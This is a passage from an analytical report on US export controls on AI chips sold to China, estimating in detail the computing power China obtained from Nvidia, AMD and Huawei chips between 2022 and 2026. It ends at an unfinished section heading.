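The earlier example of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on twenty H100s shows why. Producing one fragment of a word took 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds of reading from memory. H20s, with 15% of the arithmetic speed, would take 0.33 milliseconds for the arithmetic, which a user would never notice next to the 27. The slower arithmetic matters when an operator handles many requests together. On these simplified figures, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 80 simultaneous requests on H20s, compared with about 540 on H100s. The H20 is therefore best at giving fast answers to modest numbers of users at a time, and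 loses its advantage when an operator wants the cheapest answers in bulk.

Training does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the parameters, so the H20 performs poorly at it. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, plus space, power and networking for all of them. The table shows how this affected the price of computing power, using ChinaTalk's sales figures and the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges.

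| Chip | Main period of legal sales to China | TPP | Estimated sales | H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 4,992 | 121,000 | 38,000 | $39,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | About 15,800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | $30,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 2,368 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | $82,000 |

Chinese companies bought an estimated 1.5 million H20s, a figure with some outside support. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that analysts put 2024 shipments at about one million, and Blablová and Rahman give a similar total for all Nvidia chips legally delivered to China that year. For the same amount of arithmetic, Chinese developers paid nearly three times as much for H20s as they had for H800s a year earlier.

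China imported slightly more computing power per month in the H20 period than in the year of the A800 and H800, because it spent far more. But purchases in the rest of the world grew much faster. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in 2023 and 13% in the H20 period. Since each dollar bought about a third as much computing power in China as elsewhere in the H20 period, China's share of the computing power Nvidia sold fell from about 20% to about 5%. This drop is the best evidence that the October 2023 limits had a large effect on the supply available for training.

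The limits had much less effect on inference. If each H20 is worth at least one H100 when memory is the bottleneck, then the 1.5 million sold were worth at least 1.5 million H100s for such work, more than six times their total in H100e. Raimondo had spoken of slowing the development of frontier models, so officials may have accepted this trade-off. It became worse for the US as developers began making models produce long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses much more inference.

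### AMD's MI309 and MI308

AMD was slower than Nvidia to make a chip for China. It could have tried selling an MI250 with slower links under the first rule, but there is no sign that it did. On 1 August 2023, eleven weeks before the US changed the rules, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that the company was exploring a compliant chip for Chinese customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AMD Exploring New AI Chip to Comply With US Controls* (2023).

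The new limits were a bigger problem for AMD's MI300X, launched in December 2023, than the old ones had been for the MI250. Slides from AMD (2024) list the MI300X at 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 20,900. AMD would have had to cut that speed by 77% to get the chip out of the upper tier.

AMD's first attempt was the MI309. *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip* (Lee and Hawkins, 2024) reported in March 2024, citing unnamed sources, that AMD had hoped for approval from the Commerce Department, but officials said the chip was still too powerful and told AMD to apply for a licence. AMD never published the chip's specifications. Its total processing performance may have exceeded 4,800, or it may have been in the lower tier and officials objected to a notification, in which case meeting the published limits would not have been enough to avoid needing a licence.

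AMD then developed the MI308, another reduced version of the MI300. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether AMD shipped many of them before April 2025, when the government imposed a licence requirement on both the MI308 and the H20. The H20 was still below every limit in the October 2023 rule, so officials had to go beyond those limits to restrict it. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) warned of charges of up to about $800 million for inventory and purchase commitments. NBC Miami reported that Nvidia expected a charge of about $5.5 billion for the H20.

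AMD's loss was smaller than Nvidia's in dollars but larger relative to its accelerator business. According to The Next Platform's *China Export Controls Whack AMD Datacenter GPU Business* (2025), AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion of sales in 2025, $700 million of it in the second quarter. That was about a fifth of the accelerator revenue The Next Platform had forecast for AMD that year. It estimated, using AMD's ratio of lost sales to write-down, that Nvidia would lose $10.3 billion, or about 6% of its expected accelerator sales. AMD's business in China was now large enough for a restriction to hurt, unlike in 2022.

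The government changed course within three months. In July 2025 it said it would review licence applications for the MI308 and H20. Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. AMD received some licences and began shipping in the last quarter. AMD (2026) reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in that quarter and forecast about $100 million for the next. AMD also reversed about $360 million of the earlier write-down, which left a net charge of about $440 million for 2025.

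In an unusual arrangement, US officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) notes that the government had published no regulation requiring it. On $390 million of sales, the fee would be about $59 million. This might raise the price of a chip somewhat, but it does not limit how many chips China gets.

Su also told analysts not to expect more than the $100 million, because the recent sales came from an earlier licence and further approvals were uncertain (Gairola, 2026, *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says Company Is Not Forecasting Any China AI*). Chinese analysts quoted by Asia Times expected their own government's policies to limit sales of the MI308 too, as they had with the H20.

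### How much computing power the MI308 added

ChinaTalk counts 32,500 MI308s in China and converts them to 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 of an H100 each. This ratio is too high, because any chip with a TPP below 4,800 performs fewer than 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 0.3 of an H100. Dividing the 16-bit speed of the full MI300X by the 8-bit speed of the H100 gives almost exactly 0.66, so the calculation probably used the wrong chip and the wrong number format.

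At 0.3 each, the 32,500 chips come to at most about 9,900 H100e. If the MI308 matches the H20, as sources cited by the technology site Fudzilla suggest, the total is nearer 4,900. AMD's chips therefore supplied 2% to 4% as much computing power as the H20, instead of the almost 10% that ChinaTalk's conversion implies. That is still more than the 0.9% they supplied relative to the A100 in 2022, but the increase is much smaller than ChinaTalk's conversion would suggest.

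The number of chips is uncertain too. At $12,000 each, the estimated 32,500 chips would cost exactly $390 million, which equals AMD's sales for the last quarter of 2025, so the estimate may leave out chips sold before April. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that the research firm IDC counted 160,000 AMD units shipped in China that year. At the same price, those would have cost $1.9 billion. The Next Platform estimates AMD's worldwide accelerator sales in the first quarter of 2025 at $1.16 billion. Even if all of those sales were to China, adding the $390 million would bring the total to only $1.55 billion, so IDC probably included cheaper cards. If all 160,000 units were MI308s, they would add at most 49,000 H100e, less than half of what the H800 supplied.

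### What the delay was worth

Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules faster than the government changed the rules. The A800 appeared within weeks, and the H20 within about four months, because scaling down an existing chip takes far less work than designing a new one. The US took a year to restrict the A800 and H800. It then allowed H20 sales for 14 months, despite Raimondo's promise of annual updates.

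The first delay gave Chinese companies an estimated 95,000 H100e more computing power than they would have had if the October 2023 limits had applied from the start. They spent roughly $4.9 billion on A800s and H800s, at Epoch AI's prices, and got about 155,000 H100e. The same money spent on chips like the H20 would have bought about 60,000. The difference is a fifth of all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has legally imported. This comparison assumes that Nvidia could have supplied an H20 in 2022 and that buyers would have spent as much on it. If they had spent less, the delay would have gained them more computing power. It also covers only arithmetic performance, and for inference the H20s might have been the better purchase.

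Most of that benefit came late in the year. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts H800 sales in the first three months of 2023 at about 7,400 (range 6,000 to 9,300), so more than 100,000 of the 116,000 must have been sold between April and October. If the US had corrected the rule after six months, it would have prevented most H800 sales. The problem was already public by then, because the A800 had been on the market from the beginning.

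The H800s also remained useful after the restriction. In March 2024, according to Lee and Hawkins, Tencent and the search company Baidu said they had enough powerful Nvidia chips to keep improving their chatbots for another year or two. The 116,000 H800s could do as much training computation as 780,000 H20s, more than half of all the H20s China later bought. If they had all worked on training for a year at the speed H100s sustained in tests, they would have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations, five times the number used for Grok 4. This is an upper limit, because no Chinese developer owned more than a fraction of the H800s and real training runs are less efficient than such tests.

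Faster revisions would also have had drawbacks. Companies order chips months ahead, and the April 2025 requirement left AMD and Nvidia with billions of dollars of stock built to comply with the existing rules. When a limit is published, companies know in advance what they may sell, but they also know exactly how good a chip they can design for China. In 2023, officials could have limited memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic performance, which would have excluded the H20 before Nvidia built it. But they would have had to decide that Chinese inference was worth restricting, and the US government has gone back and forth on that question since.

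By late 2025 the government was also judging new designs individually. President Trump refused to let China have the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to the Institute for Progress. In January 2026 the US opened a licensing route for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but only for products readily available to American customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, this effectively excludes chips made only for China.

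## Licensed sales reopened in 2026: Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Unlike the H20, the H200 is not a slowed-down version made for the Chinese market. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the decision followed Trump's October summit with Xi Jinping in South Korea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also spent months lobbying for it.

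By May 2026 Washington had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to China. By late October Nvidia had probably sold fewer than 100,000 of them, largely because the Chinese government would not let its companies buy more. This suggests that American limits were not the main thing holding down China's supply of chips, since imports should otherwise have risen sharply once Washington approved sales.

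### What the US agreed to license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, kept the licence requirement but moved applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

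These limits are generous. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the upper-tier limit of October 2023. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, the same as the MI300X, so officials seem to have set the ceiling just high enough to include it. Both chips are also within the memory bandwidth limit.

For a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security required that the Chinese buyer have compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the product's performance and security. The exporter also had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a commentary in favour of the change, adds that exports to China could not exceed 50% of the amount sold to US customers.

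The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to qualify for the easier review, a chip has to be shipped to the United States and then exported to China.

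The detour also lets the government collect its 25%. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to a narrow set of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors* lists exemptions for US data centres and for repairs. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government charges the chips on their way in. Some commentators still regard the arrangement as an illegal fee for a licence, according to Brookings. But it has a published legal basis, unlike the 15% share that officials had expected from sales of the H20 and MI308.

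### Who received approval

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's records for these chips from December 2025 to May 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), citing a BIS summary dated 11 May, reports that companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications.

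EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the larger approvals by buyer and supplier. The table groups subsidiaries with their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Kuaishou (video platform) | None listed | 75,000 |
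| DiDi (ride-hailing) | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD (carmaker) | 4,000 | None listed |
| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

The list accounts for 572,000 chips but does not divide the other 307,868 between the two suppliers, so AMD's share of the approvals was between 34% and 69%. That is a large share for a company that had sold China so few accelerators before the controls. But the approvals may reflect the licensing system more than Chinese demand for AMD's chips. The number 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that officials capped each buyer's purchases from each supplier. A company that wanted more than 75,000 Nvidia chips might well have requested AMD's too. Nvidia had applied in December to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

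In H100-equivalents (H100e), an H200 counts as 1 and an MI325X as about 1.3. The approved chips total between 0.98 and 1.07 million H100e, depending on how the chips not broken down by model are split between the two. By ChinaTalk's estimates, that is roughly twice all the computing power China had legally imported up to then.

The approvals are hard to reconcile with the military reasons for the original controls. The committee pointed out that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together received approval for 272,000 chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon listed some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. The committee also objected that Nvidia's applications named intermediaries that could be fronts for smuggling. The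 Commerce Department replied that its January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

### What arrived

The records, which stop in May, mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries began late. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

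Nvidia's accounts give the best total. Licensed H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced a halt to these shipments on 17 November without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent.

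At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. That is broadly consistent with Reuters' separate report that several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, since smaller buyers and chips still in transit could account for the rest. Nvidia's August forecast is a reason for caution about the halt. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the company had forecast no data-centre revenue from China for the quarter in which it then made $2.4 billion. Its November forecast again excludes such sales.

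There is no similar evidence of MI325X deliveries. AMD responded to the release of the records by saying that it complies with export law, which does not establish whether it has shipped any of the chips.

A much larger number of H200s may be waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who put the stock there at about 600,000. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales to China. BIS had approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips by May, and exports to Hong Kong need a licence just as exports to the mainland do. Later approvals could explain the gap, or the sources may have counted chips that Nvidia had built for China and stored elsewhere. The Financial Times had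 reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 such chips.

At the speed that H100s sustained in tests, 10,000 H200s would need about 800 days to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took. A company with its full licensed allowance of 75,000 would need about 106 days. A company could therefore probably attempt such a run in a useful time with the number of chips BIS approved, but not with the number that arrived, unless it had other chips to add.

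### How Beijing held purchases down

Chinese companies also needed permission from their own government. Tom's Hardware reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase individually. Officials wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland and steered them towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips.

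In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. This is a sensible way to divide the quota if the aim is to support domestic chipmakers. Inference is easier to move to unfamiliar hardware and gives those chipmakers a large, steady market, while the developers of leading models keep Nvidia's chips for training, where using a substitute would hurt them most.

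The companies themselves clearly wanted more. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The 25% US tariff is small next to that increase, so it probably deterred few buyers. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export limits, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than fourteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200-class sales in its best quarter.

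China limited H200 sales more tightly than the US did in 2026. BIS had approved at least 272,000 Nvidia chips by May, while Beijing was considering allowing fewer than 200,000. American policy still mattered a great deal, because three quarters of the chips that companies wanted to sell lacked BIS approval, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. But the number of chips in China at the end of 2026 doesn't measure what American controls achieved, because Beijing's own limits caused some of the shortage.

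The controls may have caused that choice. Beijing has watched Washington restrict the A100, then the A800, then the H20, so it has good reason to doubt that it can rely on the H200. If so, the earlier controls kept reducing China's imports after the US had relaxed them, while also strengthening China's domestic industry. But Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, and the public evidence doesn't show how much the controls added to that effort.

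### The case for withholding

Jake Sullivan, by then out of office, called Trump's decision "nuts" and said that China's leaders "can't believe their luck". The most detailed argument against the sales is McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations soon after the announcement. It concludes that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The argument rests on four premises, some of which have held up better than others.

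McGuire starts from the premise that the US has a clear advantage over China only in computing power, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. This is probably too strong, since American developers also have far more money, but his argument depends only on chips being a serious constraint on Chinese developers. DeepSeek has repeatedly described computing power as its biggest constraint, and the tripling of H200 server prices also suggests that chips are hard to get.

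In McGuire's high case for China's own production, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, well above most outside estimates. He cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, delivers 60% of an H100's performance. Four million chips at that level would equal 2.4 million H100s, and the models planned for 2027 are slower on paper than the 910C. Three million H200s would exceed that, so his arithmetic is right if his production figures are correct.

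The third premise is McGuire's assumed volume of three million chips. This was close to what the sellers wanted. They applied to export 3.4 million chips in six months, although some applications may have been inflated or overlapped. But McGuire's figure was more than three times what the US had approved by May. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would still have added more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output, which McGuire's median case puts at one million chips. The chips Nvidia had sold by October had as much computing power as about 100,000 to 160,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 10% to 16% of that output.

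McGuire also expected Chinese companies to concentrate the chips in a few enormous data centres. Three million H200s split among four companies would give each 750,000, nearly three times as many as the largest data centre then operating had. The licences allowed each company to buy a tenth of that number from Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent could have doubled their totals by also buying AMD chips, but combining two suppliers' hardware in one training run is difficult.

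Beijing's behaviour was the bigger surprise for this side of the argument. When China discouraged purchases of the weaker H20, McGuire judged that it was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The US then offered much better chips, but Beijing still blocked most of them. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but after nearly a year it seems more likely that the government really wanted to reduce dependence and would accept a shortage to do so. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had drawn a similar conclusion by January. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites his remark that China was "rejecting" the H200.

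McGuire's warning was conditional on large sales, and nothing in 2026 refutes it. Such sales would very likely have had the effect he described. The danger was smaller than he suggested because the licences were limited and China refused much of what they allowed. If the US government relied on those refusals, it would be letting Beijing decide how many chips China gets.

### The case for selling

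The Brookings commentary of 26 February 2026 makes the opposite case. Its argument depends on how close we are to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence were near and required the best chips, a delay of a few years could give the US a permanent lead. The commentary credits this framing to an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman. It then argues that progress has slowed, saying that "AI scaling seems to have hit a wall" and that leading models have become hard to tell apart. It concludes that without a prospect of superintelligence, strict controls mainly reduce American companies' sales.

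The plateau in AI progress that the commentary described did not last. Later in 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but the commentary had relied on the plateau to conclude that it was not. By the commentary's own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger than it was in February.

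Whether controls make sense also depends less on superintelligence than Brookings suggests. The government's original reasons were military uses and surveillance, and neither requires superhuman AI. More computing power lets a country run more AI systems for its businesses and armed forces even if the systems themselves stop improving. How soon AI becomes extremely powerful is still one of several considerations, because controls do most of their good early and may do most of their harm later, once a protected Chinese industry has matured.

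Brookings also argues that controls achieve little, citing good Chinese models, including one that Zhipu built on Huawei chips. These models show that controls did not stop Chinese developers, but not how much the controls slowed them.

The remaining premise is that relaxing the controls would let American companies back into the market and slow the growth of Chinese rivals. Huang made the same argument in remarks for congressional investigators on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him as saying that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market to expand in, which he compared to the US losing its lead in 5G mobile networks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took the opposite position in July, saying that the US "should not sell powerful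 chips or chipmaking equipment to China". Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

The events of 2026 don't fit Huang's argument well. Washington allowed sales again, but Beijing limited imports itself, which kept Huawei's market protected. In 2025 Huang had valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Even if Nvidia had repeated its $2.4 billion quarter all year, it would have earned less than a fifth of that. Nvidia took a $400 million charge on H200s in the first half of its financial year, and told investors that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling everything it had licences for. Huang could fairly answer that three years of American restrictions had already made Beijing distrust American suppliers, and that relaxing the restrictions earlier would have worked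 better. If so, the lost market would be hard to recover now, whatever Washington does.

The licences may not last long enough for a fuller test. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him do it.

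## Huawei's Ascend chips and the limits of domestic substitution

Beijing turned away most of the H200s offered in 2026 because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese accelerators. Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company that designs the Ascend chips, supplies about half of those. In a 2026 study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimates that the company made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output that year. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that US rules no longer allow anyone to sell to China.

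### Making the processor

Before the controls, a Chinese designer could have TSMC manufacture its processors and could buy memory from South Korea. With both routes closed, China has to make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, join them in one package, and write software that makes the chips usable.

A factory makes processors by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, layer after layer, then cutting the wafer into pieces called dies. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which American and allied controls keep out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to build up a fine pattern. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

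Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. It expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because TSMC keeps improving and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines by then.

Manufacturing defects are an especially serious problem for AI chips because the dies are so large. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any defect is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

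The same formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. These percentages are only illustrative. Blablová and Rahman cited reports in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's dies worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's. But smaller dies are more likely to work, which is probably why Huawei chose them when it came to rely more on SMIC.

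Both chips contain two dies, so the 950 has 40% less silicon than the 910C. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, a third below the 910C's 12,000. The 950 may still be faster for models that use FP8, a common 8-bit number format, because the 910C has no built-in support for it.

Many of the 910C's dies came from Taiwan. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman put the number of dies at more than two million, and McGuire at nearly three million. TSMC has stopped supplying Sophgo and maintains that it followed the rules.

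Epoch AI's production figures imply that the 910-series chips Huawei made from late 2024 to the end of 2026 would have used about three million dies, including those lost in packaging. TSMC could therefore have made nearly all of those dies. If it did, Huawei's 2025 output provides very little evidence of what SMIC can do, and the 950 is the first real test of SMIC's ability.

### Memory, packaging and software

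Memory is a tighter limit than processors for now. AI chips like Ascend use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin, stacked memory dies connected by vertical wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea dominate the HBM market, along with the American company Micron. In December 2024 the US restricted sales of advanced HBM to China.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI uses estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

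Huawei designed the 950 around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Processing a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while producing the answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells a version for each stage. The 950PR processes prompts. Its memory has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and is probably an ordinary kind that CXMT can make in bulk. The 950DT uses HBM with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, and Huawei intends it for producing answers and for training.

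The controls restrict packaging least. Chinese firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI's survey of stacking and bonding tools finds that the US restricts exports of some of the machines that etch holes for the vertical wires, and of the machines that fill those holes with metal. China can still import most of the equipment for aligning, bonding, cutting and inspecting the dies without restriction. Yields still matter because a failed package wastes every good die inside it. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei loses a fifth of its memory at this stage.

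Export controls do not prevent Huawei from writing software, but its platform, CANN, appeared more than a decade after Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that developers found CANN unstable and poorly documented. Huawei sends engineers to large customers to help them move their programs to CANN. It has also published much of CANN's code, and the Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming.

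The controls may help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia improved CUDA by fixing problems that demanding customers ran into, and Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips now run into problems that Huawei can fix in its own software. Epoch AI considers this process promising but early, and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Where the chips of 2026 come from

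Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The table gives its median estimates. The H100e column uses Epoch AI's conversion rates of about 0.5 of an H100 for either version of the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled in 2024 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
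| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The stockpile is the best documented of the foreign sources. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, including the fifth lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 910C chips, which need 128 gigabytes each. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because Huawei probably also used smuggled memory in 2025 and so drew less from the stockpile.

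It infers the smuggled amounts from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and calls this part of the estimate highly speculative. If no memory was smuggled, the total would fall by about 230,000 chips, or 15%. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also assumes that Huawei ships a version of the 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory. With the full 144 gigabytes per chip, the same supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips.

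Half of the total comes from the largest entry, the 950PR, which is based on a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Shipments so far suggest the plan was realistic. The market research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei chips in 2025, very close to Epoch AI's figure, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC counted 572,000 for the first half of 2026. In 2025 Huawei shipped up to 1.7 times as many chips in the second half as in the first. A similar rise would bring the 2026 total to about 1.5 million.

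That is much more than most people expected. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department had predicted 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025, and that SemiAnalysis had predicted 200,000 to 300,000 because of the HBM shortage. SemiAnalysis was right that memory was the bottleneck, but Huawei had evidently set aside or found more of it than SemiAnalysis assumed.

### How the gap reaches 25 times

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is much larger in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, 3.9 times as many as Huawei's 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100e each (23 million divided by 5.9 million) and Huawei's average 0.59 (880,000 divided by 1.5 million), so each Nvidia chip has 6.6 times as much computing power. Multiplying the two ratios gives 26, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. Even at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty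 range for Huawei, the company would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

This comparison uses peak arithmetic speeds. The gap in practice is probably wider because Huawei's software is immature, but the chips are closer in memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but less than a sixth of its 4-bit arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half as much as a B300, which would make the two chips equal in bandwidth per dollar. But Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the chip, up 20% to 50% in two months. At that price, a buyer gets about half as much bandwidth per dollar as with a B300 and a sixth as much arithmetic. The 950PR, which avoids HBM, is much better value.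 It costs a little over 80,000 yuan and offers about half as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300.

The price of memory explains most of the increase. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says that a unit of advanced HBM now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship, the 960DT, because Chinese makers can't produce enough. HBM is scarce everywhere in 2026, so export controls did not cause all of the rise in HBM prices, but Reuters' sources say that Chinese buyers typically pay several times as much as buyers elsewhere.

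### When the stockpile runs out

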